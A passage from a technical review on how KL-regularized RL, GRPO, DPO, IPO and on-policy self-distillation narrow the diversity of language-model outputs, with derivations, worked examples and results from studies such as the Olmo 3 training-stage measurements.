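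How long the drift lasts depends on the reward. With a checker that marks answers right or wrong, a group whose answers are all correct produces no update, so drift stops once the policy stops making mistakes. A reward model rarely gives exact ties. If it scores two equally good responses 0.701 and 0.700, GRPO's normalization turns those scores into +1 and −1, so a meaningless difference affects the update as much as a large one. Training can then go on shifting probability among good responses indefinitely. This is drift if the differences are random, but selection if they consistently favour one style.

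Errors by the checker need not change which responses win. Rad and colleagues show that, if the errors do not depend on the solution method, correct answers still take over, only more slowly, as long as the checker accepts them more often than incorrect ones. If it accepts both equally often, the policy drifts with no average push towards either. In their tests with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct answers more often and fell when it accepted incorrect ones more often. A checker that rejects an unusual but correct method more often than other correct methods can affect which responses win, because it lowers that method's fitness.

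The training signal for a response weakens gradually as the response becomes rarer. Lochab and colleagues instead treat $1/K$, where $K$ is the group size, as a threshold below which a response gets almost no signal and cannot recover. A response with a probability of 0.001 appears in about one in 16 groups of 64. When it appears and succeeds, each copy raises its logit as much as a copy of any other correct response raises its own. But competing responses also gain in the other 15 groups, so the rare response can lose probability for a long time before it has a chance to regain any.

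### Where the comparison breaks down

One language model answers many prompts with the same parameters, so training on one prompt can make a mode more or less common on another. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning a model to answer questions labelled A and refuse those labelled B when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. They then trained it with GRPO and a KL penalty on the B questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% on the B questions. It also rose from 40% to 95% on the A questions, which supplied no rewards, and accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%. Because the researchers built in the link between language and refusal, the experiment shows that such spillover can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. A partial parallel in evolution is the spread of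 traits that happen to accompany a beneficial one.

In the small model, a response that isn't sampled keeps its logit. But responses in a neural network share parameters, so an update to one usually affects others that resemble it, even if they were never sampled. A proof with a diagram might become more likely because training rewarded a different diagram proof, or less likely because training penalized a failed attempt with similar wording. The replicator equation has no term for resemblance, so it cannot predict which effect will be stronger.

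Even the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability depends on which parameters the responses share. Suppose the response at 0.3 is really three wordings of one idea with a probability of 0.1 each, while the response at 0.2 has only one wording. If every wording had its own logit, the plain gradient would initially make the second idea grow about 1.4 times as fast as the first, relative to its probability. The gradient favours the most likely individual text, which may not express the most common idea. The worked example fits better when one early token determines the idea, because all later wordings then depend on that token. This is the case in the grid experiment, where many paths cross the same squares and share the choices made there. If each path had its own logit, equally likely paths would have grown at the same rate, and the endpoints would have kept their ratio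 of 5 to 1.

Training has no separate mutation step either. An evolutionary algorithm alters copies of its current candidates, whereas a model draws each response afresh from its whole distribution. Rad and colleagues point out that a mode with zero probability could never appear. Probabilities can only approach that limit when logits are finite, because softmax then gives every possible text some probability, so no response becomes strictly extinct. In practice, though, a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never be sampled. Fabbricatore and Palyulin derive a mutation-like term that pushes probabilities away from 0 and 1, but it comes from the curvature of the softmax function and creates no new responses. Their approximation cannot hold for very rare responses, because it gives a positive push even at a probability of zero, where the algorithm would never sample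 the response.

The reference model, which has no counterpart in simple selection, resembles steady migration from a source population that never changes. The KL penalty also resembles fitness sharing in that both lower the fitness of a type as it becomes more common. However, the KL penalty penalizes departure from the reference shares rather than crowding itself. If the reference model suggests taking a walk nine times as often as reading a novel, and the two suggestions are equally good, the penalty favours keeping that nine-to-one ratio.

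Finally, a policy is one model rather than a population. A type that disappears from a population of 64 is gone until mutation recreates it. But if a response with a probability of 5% is missing from a group of 64 samples, its probability is still about 5% when the next group is drawn, apart from the effect of that single update. The group is more like a sample of the policy than a generation of parents, so sudden accidental loss is much less likely than in an evolutionary algorithm with a population of the same size. But a single policy has no islands, or separate subpopulations, where a mode could develop in isolation, because every update changes the parameters that all the modes share.

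## How the training objective itself sets the final diversity

Perfectly optimizing a KL-regularized objective would bring the policy to a specific target distribution. The rewards, the reference model and the KL strength β determine how diverse that distribution is. It can be very narrow even if the training algorithm itself doesn't reduce diversity.

### The optimum as rounds of selection

For a single prompt, writing each reward $r$ in the objective as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combining the logarithms gives

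$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Any other policy scores $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ below it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to show that maximizing the regularized reward is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from $\pi^*$.

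Proportionate selection leads to the same formula. Suppose each response's initial share of a population is its probability under the reference model, and its fitness is $e^{r}$. After $t$ generations, its share is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{rt}$, and setting $t=1/\beta$ gives $\pi^*$. Perfectly optimized KL-regularized training is equivalent to $1/\beta$ rounds of selection among the reference model's responses, with no mutation and a population so large that there is no drift. This is 10 rounds at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. Because β fixes the number of rounds, training for longer doesn't add any. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, which doubles the number of rounds, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

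### How small reward differences grow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the target through the ratio between two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference model finds both responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one ends up 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the factor exceeds $10^{43}$. A judge scoring from 0 to 1 could easily produce a gap of 0.1 by chance.

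A low β can favour a rare response over a common one if the rare one has a higher reward. In one of the paper's examples, a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a response about one-seventh as likely has a reward of 1. The target favours the common response when β is above 0.132 and the rare, better one when β is below it. Lowering β therefore makes rare, better responses more likely but reduces variety among responses of similar quality.

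When two responses have equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare. This differs from the exponential gaps because the target only preserves an imbalance that already existed.

Training can still reduce diversity when answers earn equal rewards. The preprint of the same work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describes an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to output 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run settled on a single answer. In most runs it was 1, which the original model already favoured. The target distribution includes both answers and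 gives 1 the higher probability, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached it.

The objective does little to prevent this loss of diversity. Dropping one of two equally likely answers increases the penalty by β log 2, which is about 0.02 at β = 0.03, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Drift and the probability multiplier in the plain gradient can therefore move a policy far from its target before the penalty has much effect.

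### Why forward KL is not an automatic remedy

The usual penalty, reverse KL, is an average over the policy's own responses. Forward KL averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's responses, so it becomes very large if the policy stops producing responses that the reference model often produces. Many researchers therefore expect forward KL to preserve more modes.

According to GX-Chen and colleagues, this intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated one. A sufficiently flexible model can match a complicated target under either divergence. In KL-regularized training, switching to forward KL changes the target itself, which becomes

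$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that an ordinary reverse-KL penalty would give the same target after a change to the rewards that preserves their order, so forward KL cannot break ties in favour of rare responses either.

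When the rewards are unequal, however, the two targets can differ greatly. The table shows the results of both formulas for two responses with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

| KL strength β | Share of the lower-scoring response, reverse KL | Share of the lower-scoring response, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0% | 0.5% |

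As β falls, the lower-scoring response's share shrinks exponentially with reverse KL but much more slowly with forward KL, roughly in proportion to β. Even so, a response with a 0.5% share would be missing from most groups of 64 samples. *The Choice of Divergence* reports better pass@1 and pass@k with mass-covering penalties, so the choice of divergence can matter in practice, though it offers no guarantee.

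### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the same formula to people who disagree. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model sets the difference between their rewards to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting this into the target gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

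Suppose 60% of raters prefer suggesting a walk to suggesting baking bread, and the reference model makes both suggestions equally often. The odds in favour of the walk are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the target raises these odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model would suggest the walk 98.3% of the time. The table shows the results for other majorities, again with equal reference probabilities.

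| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which covers the last two columns. They suggest that training would also make the model choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if raters hardly care which. But by their formula, a 51% preference has this effect only when β is near 0.01. The effect never occurs if raters are evenly split and the reference model uses both words equally often.

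Sharpening a majority is not always harmful. On one widely used dataset, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives the correct answer 98.3% of the time is an improvement. The formula gives the same 98.3% when the split reflects a real difference in taste.

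*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every response keeps a probability above zero. That is consistent with these numbers. At β = 0.1, a view that 20% of raters hold still has a probability above zero, although the model expresses it only about once in a million responses.

Without a KL penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response, so Slocum and colleagues' attribution of the loss of diversity to the penalty is misleading if taken literally. The KL divergence combines the policy's entropy with a measure of how likely its responses are under the reference model, and their more precise point is that a single coefficient, β, weights both equally. Raising β to 1 stops the sharpening, but it also gives the reference model's tendencies much more influence over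 the result. They propose soft preference learning, which sets the two weights separately.

### When the reference model outweighs people's preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with β = 1 and a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly, the trained model matches those preferences only if the reference model is neutral between the responses. If the reference model gives A 99% of the probability and B 1%, and 60% of people prefer B, the trained model still chooses A 98.5% of the time. In the limit where the reference model never produces B, the trained model never produces it either, regardless of people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

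Lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but amplifies the preference. In this example, B's share rises from 1.5% at β = 1 to 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. Some β between 0.05 and 0.1 would give exactly 60%, but a prompt with a different reference ratio would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove the dependence on the reference model. Early stopping doesn't remove it either, because the target is biased.

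To see how often such imbalances occur, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect response length is the cause, since each additional token lowers a response's probability.

If so, the measurement exaggerates the problem for diversity of ideas. A long response can be far less likely than a short one because its idea has many more possible wordings, each with a tiny probability, while the idea as a whole may be just as common. The target's formula also applies to whole ideas, provided that every wording of an idea earns the same reward. The relevant quantity is then the reference model's total probability for each idea, which these comparisons of individual texts do not measure.

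### When each pair has only one label

The 98.3% figure assumes a 60% preference in the training data. Most datasets contain each pair of responses only once, with one winner, so the observed win rate in every pair is 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite difference in reward produces that win rate. The DPO loss for such a pair therefore keeps falling as the winner's probability grows relative to the loser's, and it never reaches a minimum. At β = 0.1, even a predicted win rate of 99% requires the ratio between the two probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{46}$. Changing β affects how fast the ratio grows but does not stop it from growing.

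Azar and colleagues (2023) made this argument against DPO. As Calandriello and colleagues restate it, fitting a separate reward model provides some regularization, which DPO loses by skipping that step. The policy can then become under-regularized and converge on deterministic answers.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the policy's win rate against a fixed distribution of responses instead of a Bradley-Terry reward. Its target is

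$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{win rate of }y}{\beta}\right).$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exponents cannot differ by more than $1/\beta$. In the walk-and-bread example, suppose the fixed distribution contains both suggestions equally often. Each suggestion is then compared with itself half of the time and wins half of those comparisons, so the overall win rates are 55% and 45%. At β = 0.1, the walk's share becomes 73%, compared with 98.3% under DPO. Even if every rater preferred the walk, its share would be 99.3%. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid overfitting.

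How much this affects a real language model depends on what it learns from the pairs. If it memorizes each text, it is in effect training on thousands of unanimous verdicts. If it learns the general comparison between walks and bread, 1,000 pairs give it 600 wins and 400 losses, and its loss does have a finite minimum. Developers also usually stop training long before the loss approaches zero. The argument therefore describes the direction in which training pushes a model more than the typical result, and it applies most strongly to repeated passes over a small dataset.

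### Whether on-policy emphasis moves the end point

None of these causes of narrowing requires on-policy data. For a pair of responses that raters have compared many times, the loss is lowest when the win rate implied by the policy matches the observed one. If a single policy matches every pair, it minimizes every term in the loss. Multiplying the terms by positive weights, as on-policy emphasis does, then changes the path and speed of training but not its end point.

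*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a result of this kind for its own loss, which compares the policy's probabilities directly, without a reference model. Training reaches the same distribution from any starting point, even if the weight given to each pair depends on the current policy, as in WPO. The theorem assumes unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, a positive chance of sampling every pair, and a separate adjustable probability for every response. The weights must also be positive, and a pair's weight cannot depend on which response won.

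WPO's exact weight is symmetric. In the example of the teacher learning pupils' names, the comparison between flashcards and waiting starts with one-twelfth the weight of the comparison between the seating plan and waiting. Under the theorem's conditions, the flashcards only take longer to reach their final probability, and the ratio of that probability to the seating plan's is still the same as in the reference model.

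Weighting each comparison by the probability of only one of its two responses makes a common response's wins and losses count unequally. Suppose the model is initially 12 times as likely to give one of two equally good responses as the other, raters split evenly between them, β is 0.1, and the weights are exact probabilities. If only the loser's probability sets the weight, the common response's losses count for more than its wins, and the ratio settles at about 1.25 to 1. Using only the winner's probability makes its wins count for more, and the ratio grows without limit. Length-normalized weights would have weaker effects in the same directions. The loser-only version that worked well for Zhou and colleagues may therefore be better for diversity than full WPO, although they did not measure this.

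### When the data source does matter

The theorem's conditions rarely hold exactly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C by 60% each time. The model cannot fit all three, because the first two preferences imply that A should beat C 69% of the time. Training has to compromise, and the most frequent comparisons have the most influence on the result. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the final ratio of A to B is:

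| Comparisons in the data | Final ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| Almost all between A and B | 58 to 1 |
| Evenly divided among the three pairs | 15 to 1 |
| Almost all against C | 1 to 1 |

A policy that already favours the better responses mostly generates comparisons between A and B, so here on-policy sampling reduces the final diversity. Chen and colleagues prove for IPO that, when the preferences meet certain conditions, shifting samples towards higher-ranked responses widens the gaps between responses. They have a weaker result in the same direction for DPO, which covers only small shifts in sampling.

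Chen and colleagues also study pipelines that replace the reference model with the latest policy after each training round. Every replacement adds another $1/\beta$ rounds of selection. With a 60% preference and β = 0.1, the majority's choice has a probability of 98.3% after one training round and 99.9995% after three. They prove that with IPO and a consistent ranking of responses, this process drives the policy towards producing only the top response. Keeping part of the original reference model prevents complete collapse, though the policy can still come very close to it. In simulations based on human ratings of four responses per prompt, stronger updating of the reference model pushed entropy close to zero. Reusing a fixed off-policy dataset in every training round would cause the same accumulation, so updating the reference model is the cause. On-policy sampling can only add to the effect.

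When the policy is a neural network, the data source can affect the result even if the preferences are consistent. Responses share parameters, so the network may be unable to fit every pair, and the errors that remain then depend on how much weight each pair has in the loss. With few labels per pair, the DPO loss may have no finite minimum, in which case the final policy depends on the path training took before it stopped.

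Early stopping has a similar effect. Suppose the gap between each pair's current and final win rates closes at a speed proportional to the pair's weight. By the time the seating-plan comparison has closed 95% of its gap, a comparison with one-twelfth of the weight has closed only 22%. In that case, much of the seemingly permanent loss of the rarer suggestion could be due to unfinished training.

A response that never appears in the data has a weight of zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. This is the most serious exception for on-policy sampling, because the sampling may miss a rare mode for the whole run.

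Because of these exceptions, on-policy emphasis can still reduce diversity, but often not by much. In the walk-and-bread example, the reference model has two effective modes and the DPO target at β = 0.1 has 1.09. Off-policy training would also lose nearly all of the variety if it reached that target, and on-policy emphasis could remove at most the remaining 0.09. An effect of on-policy emphasis would be easiest to see among answers that the judge scores exactly equally, such as different correct solutions to a mathematics problem. The KL-regularized target keeps the reference ratios between these answers, so any narrowing among them must come from how training samples and weights answers and updates the model.

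## Diversity measured before and after preference training

In an early and widely cited study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did, both for one prompt and across prompts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that, in the same study, RLHF made no meaningful difference to the variety of instruction-following responses. Comparing against the fine-tuned model also doesn't measure how much variety fine-tuning had already removed.

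### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured every stage. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a saved copy after each step of training. Three routes lead away from the same base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training:

- Think begins with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, and then reinforcement learning.
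- Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model. It adds fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions use rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested values, most with about 500 prompts. The researchers removed the reasoning text before scoring, so the results cover only final answers. The table gives changes in mean embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over all tasks.

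| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective modes to about 1.8. Variety of wording, measured by a length-corrected count of distinct n-grams, held steady or rose. On story prompts, the Think model's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so its stories became more alike in content as their wording became more varied.

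The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct route, DPO removed 53% of the base model's diversity on news summaries and 63% on predicting a program's output. On grade-school mathematics, DPO raised diversity, and reinforcement learning then removed an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. This was the largest loss during reinforcement learning on any task in that route, and it came from training on the model's own samples.

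### How much of the loss came from removing wrong answers

On the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the fall in diversity remained when they considered only correct answers. It was under 10% on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, both sets of programming problems, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions.

In absolute terms, the narrowing on mathematics was small because the base model's correct answers were already alike. On the grade-school problems, it got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, and those correct answers had 1.7 effective modes. The fully trained models' correct answers had between 1.3 and 1.6 effective modes on most of the checkable tasks. The comparison is slightly uneven because a prompt counts only if a model answers it correctly at least twice, so the base model's figure covers fewer problems,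 and probably easier ones.

### Why this counts against a simple version of the thesis

In Olmo 3, the training stages that used the model's own outputs most lost roughly the least diversity, which suggests that training on those outputs was not the main cause of the loss. Imitating two other models reduced diversity by 62%. Most of the DPO pairs also came from other models, because the recipe contrasts a stronger model's response with a weaker one's. Only reinforcement learning sampled every response from the current policy, and its average effect ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 7%. Its objective had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

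Karouzos and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its training data, and two related teachers supply a narrow distribution. But imitation can reduce a model's diversity even when the responses are its own. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. Sixteen responses contained 47.8 different words on average before training, 22.8 after fine-tuning on the model's own highest-scoring responses, and 31.1 after DPO on its best and worst responses. The two trained models earned almost the same reward. On this task, training only on the best responses seems to reduce diversity more than contrasting them with the worst.

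The Olmo 3 routes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of on-policy data. The most serious problem is that RL-Zero changed the model very little, and training that barely changes a model will usually leave its diversity intact. The base model solved 56% of the grade-school problems in a single attempt, the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%, and Think solved 93%. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for Think and Instruct.

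On algebra problems, the RL-Zero version with mathematics rewards and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both about 49% accurate, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse. The Think model was never trained to answer without reasoning, which limits the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that switching off reasoning never restores diversity, but their results for summaries contradict this. Without reasoning, the Think model's distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on news articles. Its summaries also became much worse, so some of the extra variety is probably error.

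RL-Zero also learned largely from checkable rewards, whereas preference training usually relies on a judge that can favour one good answer over another. On average, the versions with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity and those with code rewards kept 88%. But on open-ended instructions, three of the six versions kept only about half of the base model's diversity, while the other three kept nearly all of it.

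The stage-by-stage figures also depend on where each stage started. Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of Think's fine-tuning, which removed 62%, and further fine-tuning on broader data, which restored some variety. DPO then had more variety to remove in Instruct than in Think. If DPO had come first in either route, it might have accounted for most of the fall.

These results make it unlikely that a model's own outputs are the main cause of lost diversity in a full training pipeline like Olmo 3's. They don't show whether on-policy pairs reduce diversity more than off-policy pairs within preference training, because no two of the 13 models differ only in which kind of pair they were trained on.

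### Models that are more varied than people

A fall in diversity is a defect only relative to some standard, and Skobelev and colleagues use human answers as theirs. They measure the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match, and compare the model $q$ with the human population $p$:

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

If people divide evenly among four ways to spend an afternoon, two people chosen at random agree 25% of the time. If a model suggests one of the four 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, two of its suggestions match 52% of the time, so $R$, the ratio of the two rates, is about 2.1. The model is less varied than people when $R$ is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1. For programs, where exact matches are rare, the researchers replace matching with a similarity score for code structure.

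The four models tested were small and instruction-tuned, and had already been through their developers' post-training. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, with models on both sides of the human level. Post-trained models can thus be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the task.

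Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human responses, and the median ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. They prove a bound that explains why:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

A model that fits its fine-tuning data closely enough must be about as diverse as the data. With limited data, it can be more or less diverse than the data. Random variation between training runs makes the model less diverse on average, but a systematic error can outweigh this effect if it moves probability away from the answers people give most often.

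This supports the explanation of the Olmo 3 results. A model trained by imitation picks up the diversity of its examples, whether high or low, and worked solutions from two teachers would provide little. However, the bound applies to supervised fine-tuning and does not predict diversity after DPO or reinforcement learning. A ratio of 1 also means only that the model's answers are as concentrated as people's, not that they are the same answers. If 70% of people would go for a walk and the model suggests baking bread 70% of the time, the ratio can still be 1.

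### Reusing samples in GRPO

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that more off-policy updates lower entropy in GRPO, which seems to reverse the concern about on-policy emphasis. When an implementation splits each batch of samples into parts and updates the model after each part, the later updates are off-policy because the model has changed since it generated the samples. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one, two or four updates per batch. The average entropy of the next-token distribution ended at 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 respectively, while average accuracy on mathematics tests stayed between 44% and 45%.

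"Off-policy" here means only that the samples come from the same model a few updates earlier. Making four updates per batch instead of one also quadruples the number of updates for the same number of batches. With one update per batch, the cap on how far a token's probability can move never applies, because the policy has not yet changed. In later updates, a 20% cap means that training stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2% for a token that started at 1%, and beyond 60% for one that started at 50%. When the researchers raised the cap on increases to 28%, entropy rose during training, and additional updates made it rise faster. Whether additional updates raised or lowered entropy therefore depended on the cap, so the age of the samples cannot explain the effect alone.

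In another comparison, they trained one model only on tokens from responses that scored average or better in their group, and another only on tokens from responses that scored average or worse. The first ended with an entropy of 0.015 and the second with 0.88, although their average accuracy on mathematics was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%. Both models sampled from their own policies throughout, so on-policy sampling is compatible with very high or very low entropy. Reinforcing common successes concentrates probability on them, whereas penalising common failures spreads probability to other responses. The result also fits the argument for weighting preference pairs only by the likelihood of the rejected response.

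### Feedback from a copy of the model

In on-policy self-distillation, a model generates both the responses it trains on and the feedback on them. It writes several responses to a question, and a checker identifies the correct ones. A teacher, usually a slowly updated copy of the same model, receives one of the correct responses and assigns a probability to each token in the others. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

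Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that this changes the target distribution. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $d$ a correct demonstration, each response $y$ to a given question has a score

$$s(y)=\mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid d)-\log\pi_0(y)\big],$$

which measures how much the demonstrations raise its probability on average. With an additional KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimum is

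$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/(1+\beta)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The score takes the place of the reward, and two equally correct responses can have different scores.

Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra three times as often as with a diagram, and both methods always work, so three quarters of the demonstrations use algebra. Suppose also that the teacher favours algebra by 9 to 1 after seeing an algebraic solution, and the diagram by 7 to 3 after seeing a diagram. The optimum with $\beta=0$ is a weighted geometric average of these two sets of odds, which gives algebra odds of about 4.2 to 1. KL-regularized reinforcement learning would keep the odds at 3 to 1, because both methods earn the same reward. The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, and a teacher that changes with the model could widen the gap further.

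The experiments also suggest that self-distillation reduces diversity more than GRPO does. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B answered 71.9% correctly on a single attempt after GRPO and 72.7% after self-distillation. With 16 attempts, GRPO reached 83.6% and self-distillation 78.7%. The gap was wider with an Olmo 3 model, at 84.0% and 75.5%, although self-distillation did better on questions about materials. In a separate task, a small model had to find paths through a graph whose branches carried different concepts, such as birds or fruits. Self-distillation produced the fewest concepts across 64 paths, which is a direct measure of variety in approach. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that self-distillation generally gave more repetitive responses than GRPO with Qwen3-4B, as measured by overlap in wording.

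Since GRPO and self-distillation both sample from the current policy, the difference between them must come from the feedback. In the graph task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues also replaced the model's own demonstrations with ones from other models. The trained models still had low diversity, however varied these demonstrations were. Diversity can therefore collapse without a loop in which common answers supply most of the demonstrations, though such a loop may make the collapse worse.

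The same experiments suggest that token entropy can be a misleading measure of response diversity. On the science questions, self-distillation left entropy higher than GRPO did, even though extra attempts solved fewer new problems after self-distillation. Jin and colleagues, however, found that entropy closely tracked response diversity in their mathematics runs, so its reliability evidently depends on the setting.

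### Fresh pairs compared with stored pairs

An experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of emphasising on-policy responses in DPO. Token entropy on mathematics problems fell sharply with online and semi-online DPO but not with offline DPO. They warn that the offline figure may be misleading, because they calculated it on stored responses rather than on samples from the model in training. The online model also scored higher on one test, with 58.7% accuracy against 53.7% for the offline model, so its entropy may have fallen partly because it had learned more.

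*Diverse Preference Optimization* measures diversity on a task in which the model had to invent a person, giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. Responses in the right format earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0. All valid personas therefore tie exactly, and a KL-regularized target keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 responses from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid responses.

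| Model | Valid responses | Average share of distinct attributes | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | 0 |
| Offline DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 50 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | 400 |
| Offline fine-tuning | 99.6% | 17.4% | 500 |
| Online fine-tuning | 99.5% | 17.1% | 400 |

Online DPO gave about 850 different values per attribute, compared with about 2,000 after offline DPO and 1,100 before training. The two trained models got almost the same scores from a separate reward model. This comparison is the most direct evidence that training on fresh samples can reduce the diversity of a model's responses. Offline DPO slightly reduced diversity relative to the number of valid responses, but this drop may mean nothing, because that model gave over twice as many valid responses as the untrained one, and repeats become more common as a sample grows.

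Three features limit the result. The experiment used a single prompt, so the online model kept training on the same question. The pairs in both conditions came from the model itself, either before or during training, so the experiment compares old samples with fresh ones and doesn't test other models' responses. The online model also trained for eight times as many steps, which could account for much of the gap, since the fine-tuned models trained for more similar lengths of time and hardly differed. Alternatively, DPO may react more strongly to fresh samples than fine-tuning does.

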